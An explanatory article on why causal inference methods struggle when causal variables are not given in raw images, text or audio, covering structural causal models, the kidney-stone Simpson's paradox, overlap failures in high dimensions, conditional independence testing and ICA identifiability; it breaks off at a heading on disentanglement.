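# Why causal models struggle with raw high-dimensional data whose causal variables are not given

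## What a causal model takes for granted about its variables

Causal inference studies what would happen if someone changed something, such as giving a drug, raising a tax or switching off a gene. Its methods start from a table with named columns, such as dose, age or recovery, and the analyst asks how a change in one column would alter another. Much of the data people now collect has no such columns. A photograph is a grid of pixel values, a document is a sequence of word fragments (tokens), and a recording is a sequence of air-pressure samples. Nothing in these files marks which combinations of pixels, tokens or samples are the causes and effects.

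Recordings of this kind are raw data, meaning that their individual entries are not the quantities a causal question is about. A causal variable is a quantity that an intervention can change and that can affect other quantities. Researchers disagree about how to get from raw data to causal variables. The disagreement is easiest to follow by starting with the standard theory, which works well once somebody has supplied the variables.

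### A model with three variables

Machine learning researchers mostly write causal claims as a structural causal model. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it as a set of assignments, one per variable, together with a probability distribution over noise terms:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents"), and the noise term Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. The sign := runs only from causes to effect, so a rule by which rain determines how wet the ground is cannot be rearranged into one by which wet ground determines the rain. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives the model's graph. Most work also assumes that the arrows never form a loop and that the noise terms are independent of one another.

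A medical example with real counts shows how the parts work. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) reports an earlier comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and percutaneous removal, in which the surgeon reaches the stone through a small puncture. The figures are successes out of patients treated.

| | Open surgery | Percutaneous removal |
|---|---|---|
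| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

The three variables are stone size Z, treatment T and success Y, and a plausible model is:

Z := f₁(U₁)
T := f₂(Z, U₂)
Y := f₃(Z, T, U₃)

The size of the stone influences which operation the doctors choose, and both size and operation influence whether the treatment succeeds. Size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Three-quarters of the patients with small stones had the percutaneous operation, while about three-quarters of those with large stones had open surgery. Open surgery succeeded more often for both small and large stones but less often overall, because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat.

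An intervention changes the mechanism that sets a variable and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. The notation do(T = open) means replacing the second equation with T := open and keeping the equations for Z and Y. In the graph, this removes the arrow from size to treatment. A randomised trial physically removes the same arrow, because a coin toss picks the operation regardless of the stone's size. Softer interventions alter a function or its noise without fixing a value, as when a hospital encourages open surgery without requiring it.

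The quantity of interest is usually the average treatment effect, the mean outcome if everyone were treated minus the mean outcome if no one were. Here the percutaneous operation takes the place of "no treatment", and with success coded as 1 and failure as 0 the effect is

E[Y | do(T = open)] − E[Y | do(T = percutaneous)].

The observed difference is 78.0 − 82.6, or −4.6 percentage points, and it is the wrong answer to that question. The 78.0% is an average over the patients who in fact had open surgery, 75% of whom had large stones. The 82.6% is an average over a group in which only 23% did. If everyone had the same operation, the mix of stones would be that of the whole population, 357 small to 343 large, or 51% to 49%. The adjustment formula puts those weights in:

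P(Y = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Z = z) · P(Y = 1 | T = t, Z = z)

This comes to 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0 = 83.3% for open surgery and 0.51 × 86.7 + 0.49 × 68.8 = 77.9% for the percutaneous operation. The average treatment effect is 5.4 points in favour of open surgery, whereas the raw comparison favoured the percutaneous operation.

Whether the 5.4 figure is the true effect depends on whether the model is correct. If surgeons also steered frail patients towards one operation, and frailty affects success, then the noise terms for treatment and outcome are dependent, and the figure is off by an amount that nobody can compute from the table. The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. The kidney data meet this requirement, since 24% of patients with small stones and 77% of those with large stones had open surgery. If every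 patient with large stones had been given open surgery, the table would have no success rate for the other treatment in that group, and the formula could not be calculated.

### The same assumptions in the language of potential outcomes

Statisticians and epidemiologists often work without a causal graph. Many use the potential-outcomes approach, which Jerzy Neyman introduced and Donald Rubin extended to observational data. In this approach, each patient i has two fixed numbers, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), the outcomes with and without the treatment. The effect on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) discusses why much work in economics stays closer to this tradition than to graphs.

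In the potential outcomes framework, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) is that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that there is only one version of each treatment. Vaccination can violate the first part through herd immunity, and varying doses within the treated group can violate the second. Consistency means that if patient i receives treatment t, the observed outcome is the potential outcome Yᵢ(t). Ignorability means that, among patients with the same recorded covariates, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, which rules out hidden confounders. Overlap means that patients with any given set of covariates have a nonzero probability of receiving each treatment.

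Potential outcomes and structural causal models translate into each other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that Yᵢ(t) is the value a structural causal model gives Y under do(T = t) when the noise terms take patient i's values. The potential-outcomes version is more explicit in assuming, through its "one version" clause, that the treatment is a proper variable. If "open surgery" covers two techniques with different success rates, Yᵢ(open) is not a single number. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) similarly treats the clause as one way to guarantee that a model may merge several finer treatment levels into a coarse one. There is no matching check on the covariates, because ignorability holds or fails relative to a list of them that the analyst already has.

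### Where the list of variables comes in

The nodes of a causal graph are its variables, so the variables must be chosen before the graph can be drawn. Algorithms that search for a graph consider different arrangements of arrows over a fixed set of nodes. This search is already hard, because five variables allow 29,281 acyclic graphs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. None of the graphs over ten variables includes an eleventh or splits one of the ten in two.

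The meaning of do(X = x) also depends on the list of variables. The operation replaces one equation and keeps the rest, which makes sense only if one variable can change while the mechanisms behind the others stay the same. Suppose the kidney table recorded the stone's diameter in both millimetres and inches, in separate columns. Applying do(millimetres = 20) without changing the mechanism for inches might then describe a stone that is both 20 millimetres and half an inch wide. The mathematics does not rule this out. As *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) points out, any variable that the model explains is formally eligible for a do-intervention, including immutable attributes, despite the old maxim "no causation without manipulation". Whoever draws up the list has to exclude variables that nobody could set separately.

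Adjusting for every recorded variable is not safe. Adjusting for a variable on the path from treatment to outcome removes part of the effect, and adjusting for a common consequence of two variables can create an association between them that was not there before. The data alone do not show which case applies. In early 2020, the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but lower in Italy within every age group. This is the same pattern as the kidney-stone reversal, and Bonovas and Piovani interpret it the same way, with age as the confounder. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen instead assume that the country influences the age of the typical case. Age then carries part of the country's effect, so adjusting for it would remove that part from the total effect. Their reading is better for estimating the total effect, since comparing the countries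 within age groups measures only the effect that does not run through age.

Both sides of that disagreement had a column called age, but unstructured records have no such columns. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) describes the common situation in which a text contains the confounders, but the analyst does not know in advance which of its features they are. Similarly, if the hospital had kept only scans of the kidneys, the pixels would contain information about stone size, but the adjustment formula would have no Z to sum over.

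The list of variables also matters for independence tests, the classic way to find a graph from data. If X influences Y and Y influences Z, then X and Z are dependent, but the dependence vanishes among cases with the same value of Y. If X and Z both influence Y, they start out independent and become dependent among cases with the same value of Y. Search algorithms look for these patterns and rule out graphs that do not fit, but several graphs may remain even with perfect data. The kidney-stone graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and so implies no independence. An algorithm would therefore connect all three variables without determining the direction of any arrow. The directions come from knowing that stones precede operations and operations precede results.

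Each of these tests also applies to particular variables, and its result can change if they are defined differently. The kidney study used two size classes, divided at 2 centimetres, instead of a stone's exact diameter. It counted patients with several stones in the large class. If doctors in fact chose treatment by exact diameter, then treatment still depends on diameter within each class. An independence that held given the diameter would then generally fail given the class, and adjusting for class would leave some confounding.

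Even a tidy medical table contains variables that somebody constructed. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) bases its critique of the field on this point, arguing that most work on causality "starts from the premise that the causal variables are given". The paper distinguishes passively observed data from data produced by interventions and, separately, hand-engineered data from raw data. Hand-engineered data consist of high-level, meaningful variables that may correspond, at least in part, to the nodes of the underlying causal graph, while raw data lack that structure and show nothing directly about causes. Ordinary statistical prediction works with both kinds, which helps explain why machine learning could do so well on images and speech while causal models had little to offer there. According to the paper, a good deal of prior knowledge enters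 a causal study unstated, when researchers decide what to measure.

In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) ask where the variables in a causal model come from and how many there are. When a physician tracks chosen biomarkers or an economist tracks output and taxes, an expert has settled both questions before the analysis starts, and Lange and Kording credit structural causal models with a large impact in such fields. A system that learns from video has no variables chosen for it in advance.

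### A lamp, a filter and a camera

*The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes a laboratory device consisting of a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The angle between the filters determines how much light gets through. The device produces photographs as well as a table of 41 named variables, 32 of which an experimenter can manipulate.

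Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, use five of the controls as the causal variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights (R, G, B) and the positions of the two filters (θ₁, θ₂). Now suppose that someone keeps the photographs and loses the settings. The five settings have become latent variables, variables in the model that are not themselves on record. The process that turns them into a picture is the mixing function:

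image = g(R, G, B, θ₁, θ₂)

Most of g is textbook optics. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the lamp's brightness, until the centre of the picture overexposes. The filters scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where β₀ is a small leak. Turning one filter 45 degrees away from parallel removes about half the light, and so does dimming the lamp by half. These two changes are hard to tell apart from a single pixel in the middle of the frame, which is a first hint that pixels make poor causal variables. They can be told apart from the whole picture, because reflections off the filter frames leave a halo at the edge that shows each filter's position. Different settings always produce different images, apart from the flicker and sensor noise of any real camera.

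It should therefore be possible to work backwards from a photograph to the settings that produced it. An encoder is a learned function that turns raw data into a shorter list of numbers, called the representation. The ideal encoder for the tunnel would take a photograph and return the five settings. When Gamella and colleagues trained a simple model on photographs labelled with their settings, it recovered all five reliably on new images, so the photographs do contain the information. But unlabelled photographs alone don't determine which five numbers to extract. An encoder that returned the sum and difference of the red and green brightness, instead of the two brightnesses themselves, would describe every photograph just as completely. However, an experimenter would have to change two settings at once to change the sum while holding the difference fixed.

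A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, up to stated ambiguities. In *Causal Representation Learning*, a university seminar lecture, Magliacane (2026) names the usual harmless ambiguities as the order of the recovered variables and a separate transformation of each. An encoder that lists green before red and measures both on an odd scale has still found the lights, but the one that returns sums and differences has not, because it mixes the two.

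There are four main views of where the variables should come from when nobody has supplied them.

- People must define the variables before any causal analysis begins, for instance with what *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) calls a codebook, a function that turns each text into a few chosen measurements.
- An algorithm can recover the variables from the raw data, provided that someone gathers the data under different conditions; this is the programme known as causal representation learning.
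- The right variables depend on the available actions and on the question, so that one may map the same data, as in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), to a coarser or a finer causal description.
- Large models trained on enough raw data can do the work of a causal model without anyone naming the variables in advance.

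## What goes wrong when pixels, words or sound samples serve as the variables

Giving every pixel, token or sound sample its own node in the graph lets an analyst run the usual methods without deciding where the variables should come from, but the results suffer from two kinds of problem. Some problems come from the number of columns in the data, which is 784 for a photograph of only 28 by 28 pixels. More data or extra assumptions can reduce these. Other problems arise because the columns are the wrong quantities, and these would remain even with unlimited data.

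### Pixels that share an unrecorded cause

When the lamp in the light tunnel dims, two neighbouring pixels in the bright centre of a photograph both get darker, so they are strongly correlated across photographs. Schölkopf and colleagues build on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or a third causes both. Here, neither pixel affects the other. The light causes both, but the table has no column for it.

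A search algorithm that assumes the table contains every common cause will look for a set of other pixels that accounts for the correlation. No such set exists, because every pixel has its own sensor noise and even hundreds of pixels determine the light only approximately. Given enough photographs, the algorithm connects each bright pixel to all the others, and its arrows do not correspond to any causal relations in the tunnel. Some algorithms allow for hidden common causes, but they rely on independences between variables. These pixels have none, so the algorithms could show only that they are all connected in some way.

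With a realistic number of photographs, tests can also miss true connections. Suppose a separate meter measures the light, and half of the variance in its readings comes from the light and half from its own noise. A pixel's noise has only a hundredth of the variance of the light. The correlation between the meter and any one bright pixel is then about 0.70. Among photographs in which a neighbouring pixel has the same value, the correlation falls to 0.07, because the neighbour's value already indicates the light level almost exactly. A standard test needs about 1,600 photographs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. If the analyst holds a hundred bright pixels fixed instead of one, the correlation is 0.001 and the test needs about eight million photographs.

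The PC algorithm, a standard search method, starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever the pair appears independent given some set of other variables. With a few hundred photographs, the meter would often appear independent of each of the two pixels given the other, so the algorithm would delete both lines and leave the meter connected to neither pixel.

Exact copies have the same effect however much data there is. A black-and-white photograph saved as a colour file usually stores the same number three times for each pixel, as its red, green and blue values. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a small example in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and Y is an exact function of X. The PC algorithm correctly deletes the line between X and Z, since Y accounts for that dependence. Because Y cannot vary once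 X is fixed, the algorithm then wrongly deletes the line between Y and Z, which leaves Z without any causes.

Such methods assume faithfulness, which *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, defines as the condition that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. Faithfulness can fail by coincidence in an ordinary table, for instance when two causal paths cancel exactly, but copies and near-copies of variables make it fail routinely in raw data.

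Adding the right variable to the table does not help. Suppose the meter responds to the average brightness of the picture, and the analyst adds this average as a new column beside the pixels. The pixels provide no further information about the meter once the average is known, and the average provides none once the pixels are known, yet the meter depends on both. *Factored space models* (2024) uses a vector and its mean to show that, in general, no causal graph matches such a pattern of independences.

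Experiments can get around exact dependence. ENCO, the method in *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021), learns from interventions on the variables and worked well on graphs in which most variables were exact functions of their causes. But someone has to intervene on the variables themselves, which is a problem when the variables are pixels.

### Nobody in the tunnel can set a single pixel

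No control in the tunnel can carry out do(pixel 400 = 200) on a photograph, because none changes pixel 400 while leaving alone the mechanisms behind the other pixels. An experimenter can turn up the lamp until pixel 400 reaches 200, but this also brightens most of the picture. Turning a filter has a similar effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and causes a cube to fall. Only the positions of the finger and the cube change, but many pixels change as a result. A change in the lighting or the camera's viewpoint may alter every pixel.

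Somebody could also set the pixel by editing the file, which is a real intervention and the right one for some questions. If the outcome is the label that an image classifier gives the picture, for example, then the pixels do cause the outcome. But editing the file does not change the lamp, so it cannot be used to answer a question about the tunnel.

Some causes are not visible in an image. In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built a simulated world in which heavier blocks can push lighter ones. In one version, the intensity of a block's colour shows its weight. In another, neither colour nor shape does, so a learning system can find out which block is heavier only by pushing them together. In that version, a graph over the pixels of a single image would have no node that shows the weight.

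Climate data are a more favourable case, because the temperature at a point in the Pacific is a physical quantity in a way that pixel 400 is not. Researchers run causal search algorithms with one node per grid cell to ask, for example, whether sea surface temperatures in the Pacific affect air pressure over the Atlantic. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, argue that this approach fails even here. El Niño arises from the dynamics of the whole tropical Pacific, so a single cell has no autonomous mechanism. The graph also depends strongly on the grid's resolution. Cells within the Pacific may influence one another faster than the instruments can record, which produces loops inside the region even if influence between the oceans runs only one way. In finite samples, the arrows between the two regions can point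 in conflicting directions, and it is unclear how to combine them into one answer.

Ninad and colleagues propose treating each region as one variable with many components. This avoids having to determine what a single cell causes, but it requires knowing in advance which cells belong together.

### The same cause in different places

A column in a table should mean the same thing in every row, but in raw data it often does not. Suppose a kidney stone appears on a scan as a bright disc that is equally likely to be anywhere in the frame. A small stone covers 1% of the frame and a large one 4%. Any given pixel is then bright in 1% of scans with small stones and 4% of scans with large ones, so adjusting for that pixel would leave nearly all of the confounding by stone size in place. The number of bright pixels gives the size exactly, but no single column contains that count.

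Sound has the same problem in time. Suppose an experimenter records a steady violin note with and without a mute that halves the volume, starting each recording at a random moment. Sample number 8,000 then falls at a random point in the sound wave's cycle. Its average over many recordings is zero with or without the mute, so the average treatment effect on that sample is zero, as it is for every other sample. These estimates are correct but useless for detecting the change in volume, because loudness depends on the squares of the samples averaged over time.

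Sound samples are also close to deterministic functions of one another. In a pure 440 hertz tone recorded at 16,000 samples per second, each sample equals 1.97 times the previous one minus the one before that. The same rule holds when the recording is played backwards. The samples follow this rule because the vibration of a string produced them all. Editing one sample in the file leaves the next unchanged, so the rule is not a causal equation, even though it looks like one.

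In text, different words can express the same meaning. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) discusses the biographies of political candidates, where "attorney", "JD" and "law school" can all indicate a legal background. A column that counts the word "attorney" would separate two candidates who both have a legal background but describe it differently. A column for the twelfth token of each biography would be worse, since it might hold a surname in one biography and a comma in the next.

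These problems do not depend on the number of columns. A camera with only two pixels would still record two effects of one hidden light, and an object could still move from one pixel to the other. A table of the activity of 20,000 genes has far more columns than a table of 784-pixel images, but its columns are reasonable causal variables because a laboratory can switch off many of the genes one at a time. The gene table still has the difficulties that come with size.

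### Too many graphs and too many tests

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs. For 784 variables, the number of graphs has more than 94,000 digits, so no computer could check them one by one. The figure for 784 follows from a growth formula in *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

The PC algorithm tests pairs of variables, first on their own, then with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. A picture with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, so holding one other pixel fixed could take up to 240 million tests. The work stays manageable if the early rounds delete most of the lines between variables, which may well happen in the gene table if each gene has only a few direct causes. But in the photograph, a shared light source keeps most pixels dependent on each other, whichever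 other pixels the algorithm holds fixed. Ninad and colleagues point out that mistakes in early tests can multiply in later ones.

Knowing something about the structure greatly reduces the search. An analyst who knows the order in which events happened, for instance, can rule out half of the possible arrows before the search begins.

### What an independence test can detect

Each of those tests checks whether X and Y are independent given Z. A test's level is the highest rate of false alarms it allows, often 5%, and its power is the rate at which it detects a real dependence. Suppose Z is continuous and a test keeps its false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that the test's power is then at most 5% against every continuous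 distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, whatever the sample size.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Let Z be a random number, and let X and Y each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus separate noise. X and Y are independent given Z, because Z contains everything they share. But nobody would think to check the thirtieth decimal, and without it X and Y appear strongly dependent and Z appears irrelevant. A continuous Z almost never takes the same value twice, so a test has to pool cases with similar values of Z, and here those cases have unrelated thirtieth digits. For any real conditional dependence, there is a conditionally independent case like this one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

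Many practical tests guarantee only that the false-alarm rate for each distribution eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, not that any one sample size is large enough for all distributions. The ordinary t-test for a zero mean has only this weaker guarantee, and it still detects every nonzero mean given enough data. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that no conditional independence test with this guarantee can eventually detect every dependence. For any such test, there are dependent distributions that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, however large the sample. Sutherland also constructed a test that eventually detects all dependence above a chosen threshold. This test is useful for strong effects, but the faint dependence that remains between near-copies may well fall below the threshold.

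A standard pixel takes only 256 values, but this rarely avoids the problem these theorems describe when Z consists of several pixels. When Z is discrete, an analyst can group the cases with the same value of Z and test within each group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) confirms that this can work if the same value occurs repeatedly. A single pixel repeats its values often, but the eight pixels surrounding it have 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible combinations, and exact repeats are rare in ordinary photographs.

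One solution is to assume something about how X and Y depend on Z. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than one over the sample size. In a closely related family of tests, He and colleagues trace false alarms in practice to errors in such predictions. There is some hope for images, since neural networks are good at predicting a pixel from its surroundings, but even with better predictions the analyst would still have a graph over pixels.

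### Overlap with many columns

An analyst might give up on finding a graph and just adjust for every recorded variable. With many variables, two of the assumptions from the kidney example conflict. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that more covariates usually make it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but also make the treatment more predictable. If the covariates predict the treatment perfectly, overlap fails.

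Small differences are enough to cause this when there are many of them. Suppose half the patients receive a treatment, and each patient has a list of yes-or-no features that are independent of one another within each group. Each feature is present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of controls. A feature that is present multiplies the odds that the patient is in the treated group by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and one that is absent divides them by 1.5. A typical treated patient with 100 features has 60 present and 40 absent, so the odds are

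1.5⁶⁰ / 1.5⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1.

With 784 features, as many as the pixels in the small photograph, those present typically outnumber those absent by 0.2 × 784 = 156.8. The odds are then 1.5¹⁵⁶·⁸, or about 4 × 10²⁷ to 1. An untreated patient with the same record could exist in principle, but no hospital will ever have one.

Analysts often respond by dropping the patients whose treatment was too predictable. Keeping only those with a treatment probability between 10% and 90% would leave about 6% of the patients when there are 100 features, and about one in 50 million when there are 784. The estimate would also apply only to the patients who remained.

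The example is artificial, but *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves general results of the same kind. If every unit's probability of treatment must be between 10% and 90%, there is a fixed limit on how much information all the covariates together can provide to distinguish treated units from controls, however many covariates there are. The average contribution per covariate must therefore shrink towards zero as the number of covariates grows.

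D'Amour and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the averages of the treated and control groups can differ. Suppose the covariates are the 16,000 samples in one second of audio, uncorrelated and with equal variance, and half the recordings are treated. The group means can then differ by at most about 0.02 standard deviations, averaged over the 16,000 samples. These limits apply to the whole population, so collecting more recordings does not relax them.

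High-dimensional data can still have overlap, however. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap holds whenever treatment depends on the covariates only through a summary that itself has overlap. The analyst then has to believe that adjusting for this summary alone would remove the confounding. Suppose the surgeons in the kidney study chose the operation by size class and otherwise at random. A scan with a million pixels would then predict the operation no better than the size class does, and the probability of open surgery would stay between 24% and 77% for every scan. The 784 features above reduce overlap so much because each adds new information about the treatment, whereas neighbouring pixels mostly carry the same information.

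### Documents that occur only once

A whole document can also be the treatment. Suppose researchers want to know how a candidate's biography affects the candidate's popularity, and they show each of 1,000 voters a different biography. Egami and colleagues observe that researchers cannot estimate the effect of any individual biography, because each is unique. Randomisation does not help, because they cannot separate one voter's response to a text from that voter's other opinions. Showing each biography to hundreds of voters would solve the statistical problem, but it would give a separate result for every text and would not show whether a legal background helps. To find that out, researchers have to decide which biographies count as the same treatment, for example by coding them by hand.

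Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The email's topic may affect both its tone and the speed of the reply. Adjusting for the entire text would account for the topic, but the text also determines the tone. Given the full wording, the probability that the email is polite is either 0 or 1, however many emails are collected.

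Their solution is to train a language model to predict the response time from the text, once for a polite email and once for a rude one, and to adjust for those two predictions instead of the text itself. This restores overlap if the parts of the email that carry the confounding do not fully reveal its tone.

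## Why passive data cannot say which variables are the causal ones

If pixels and sound samples make poor causal variables, an algorithm might find better ones by searching the recordings. The easiest recordings to obtain are passive data, which people collect without intervening, usually as separate samples taken under unchanging conditions. The search can succeed when the recordings are weighted sums of independent signals. For more general recordings, many sets of variables fit the data equally well.

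### Two loudspeakers and two microphones

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, describes two loudspeakers playing different pieces of music in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two signals:

X₁ = a₁₁Z₁ + a₁₂Z₂
X₂ = a₂₁Z₁ + a₂₂Z₂

The listener has only the recordings X₁ and X₂, and doesn't know the weights or the music. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) looks for weighted sums of the recordings that are statistically independent of each other. *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gave the method its standard form. It also proved that any independent signals ICA finds are the original signals (the sources), apart from their order, scale and sign, if the sources are independent, there are as many microphones as sources, the mixing can be inverted, and at most one source is Gaussian, meaning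 that its values follow the bell curve.

The search first rescales and combines the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The result can differ from the true sources only by a rotation (or a mirror image), so the search then looks for the angle of that rotation.

Suppose each of the two sources is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range. A plot of one against the other fills a square. If the angle is wrong by 45 degrees, the plot is a diamond. Its two coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be near zero.

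Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. For two sources it comes down to one equation. Let y₁ and y₂ be the true sources rotated by an angle θ, and let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of the true sources. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating it once by each therefore gives zero:

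sin θ cos θ · [(log p₂)″(z₂) − (log p₁)″(z₁)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the bracket must be zero everywhere. Since z₁ and z₂ vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both sources must be Gaussian. If at least one source is not Gaussian, the only rotations that keep the signals independent are multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the sources or flip their signs.

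Many algorithms search for the weighted sums that are least Gaussian, because adding independent signals tends to make the result more Gaussian. One measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a source spread evenly over a range. An equal mixture of two such sources has an excess kurtosis of −0.6, which indicates that the algorithm has not yet isolated a single source.

### Why Gaussian sources can be rotated

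If both sources are Gaussian with variance 1, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. It looks the same from every angle. Rotating the sources by 30 degrees gives

Z₁′ = 0.87 Z₁ + 0.50 Z₂
Z₂′ = −0.50 Z₁ + 0.87 Z₂

Each new source has variance 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the covariance between the two is −0.43 + 0.43 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new pair meets every requirement that the old pair met. But the two pairs describe the room differently. When Z₁ = 2 and Z₂ = 0, only one loudspeaker is playing, but the rotated values are 1.73 and −1, which would mean that both are playing.

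The same symmetry hides the direction of causation. Suppose that two recorded quantities, A and B, are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, which gives the covariance matrix

(1 1)
(1 2)

At least three causal models produce exactly these data. In the table, U₁, U₂, S₁ and S₂ are independent Gaussians with variance 1, while V₁ and V₂ are independent Gaussians with variances 2 and 0.5.

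| Model | Equations | Mean of B under do(A = 1) | Mean of A under do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | A := U₁, B := A + U₂ | 1 | 0 |
| B causes A | B := V₁, A := 0.5B + V₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two hidden sources cause both | A := 0.89S₁ + 0.45S₂, B := 0.45S₁ + 1.34S₂ | 0 | 0 |

A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its covariance matrix, so no test on samples of A and B can tell the three models apart. Yet they predict different results for every intervention in the table. The models are rotations of one another. Rotating U₁ and U₂ by 45 degrees gives the noise terms of the second model, apart from order and scale, and rotating them by about 27 degrees gives the hidden sources of the third.

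Non-Gaussian noise can reveal the direction of the arrow. Suppose A causes B as in the first row, but U₁ and U₂ are spread evenly over a range. The part of B that A does not explain, B − A, is independent of A. In the reverse direction, the unexplained part of A is A − 0.5B, which equals half of U₁ − U₂. When B is near its maximum, U₁ and U₂ must both be near theirs, so the unexplained part must be near zero. It therefore depends on B, and an analyst can reject the reverse model. More generally, Forré proves that the data determine the whole graph and all its coefficients for linear models without loops if the noise terms are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

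That result assumes that A and B are themselves the causal variables. Suppose instead that a hidden quantity S₁ affects B, and A is a perfect meter reading of S₁, so that A := S₁ and B := S₁ + S₂. The recorded data have the same distribution as in the first row of the table, whatever the noise distribution. But setting the meter to 1 by hand would not change B. Non-Gaussian data can therefore show the direction of causation between variables already chosen, but not whether a recorded quantity is a cause or only a measurement of one.

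### When the mixing is not linear

A camera image is a nonlinear function of the causal variables. In the light tunnel, for example, the brightness of the picture depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. Nonlinear ICA therefore allows the mixing function to be any smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal article 1999) that independence is then no longer enough to recover the sources. With no limit on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and unlike in the linear case they differ by more than order and scale.

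The argument builds on a construction that the mathematician Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Take any two recorded quantities X₁ and X₂ with a continuous joint distribution. Keep X₁, and replace X₂ by its rank among all cases that have the same value of X₁:

Z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group of cases with the same X₁, so Z₂ is independent of X₁. Replacing X₁ with its own rank among all cases gives two independent sources, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows the two ranks and the distribution can calculate X₁ and X₂ exactly.

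The construction gives different sources depending on which variable it starts with. For example, one observation of the Gaussian pair in the table might be A = 1 and B = 2. If the construction starts with A, the first source is A's rank, 0.84. The second is B's rank among cases with A = 1, where B has mean 1 and variance 1, so it is also 0.84. If it starts with B, the first source is B's rank, 0.92. The second is A's rank among cases with B = 2, where A has mean 1, so it is 0.50. Over the whole data set, the two sources are independent in both solutions.

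An analyst could also start with A + B, or with a curved function of the two. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that any such function could then count as an independent component of the data. One solution also leads to others. Two independent sources spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and any rearrangement of the square that preserves areas gives another independent pair. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) uses such rearrangements to describe an infinite family of solutions.

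The construction run backwards is a structural causal model. If it starts with A, it draws one noise term to set A and another to set B given A. Starting with B gives a model in which B causes A. Every continuous distribution over two variables therefore fits both directions if the mechanisms can be any functions. The analyst above could reject the reverse model only by assuming that the mechanisms were linear.

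### Disentanglement

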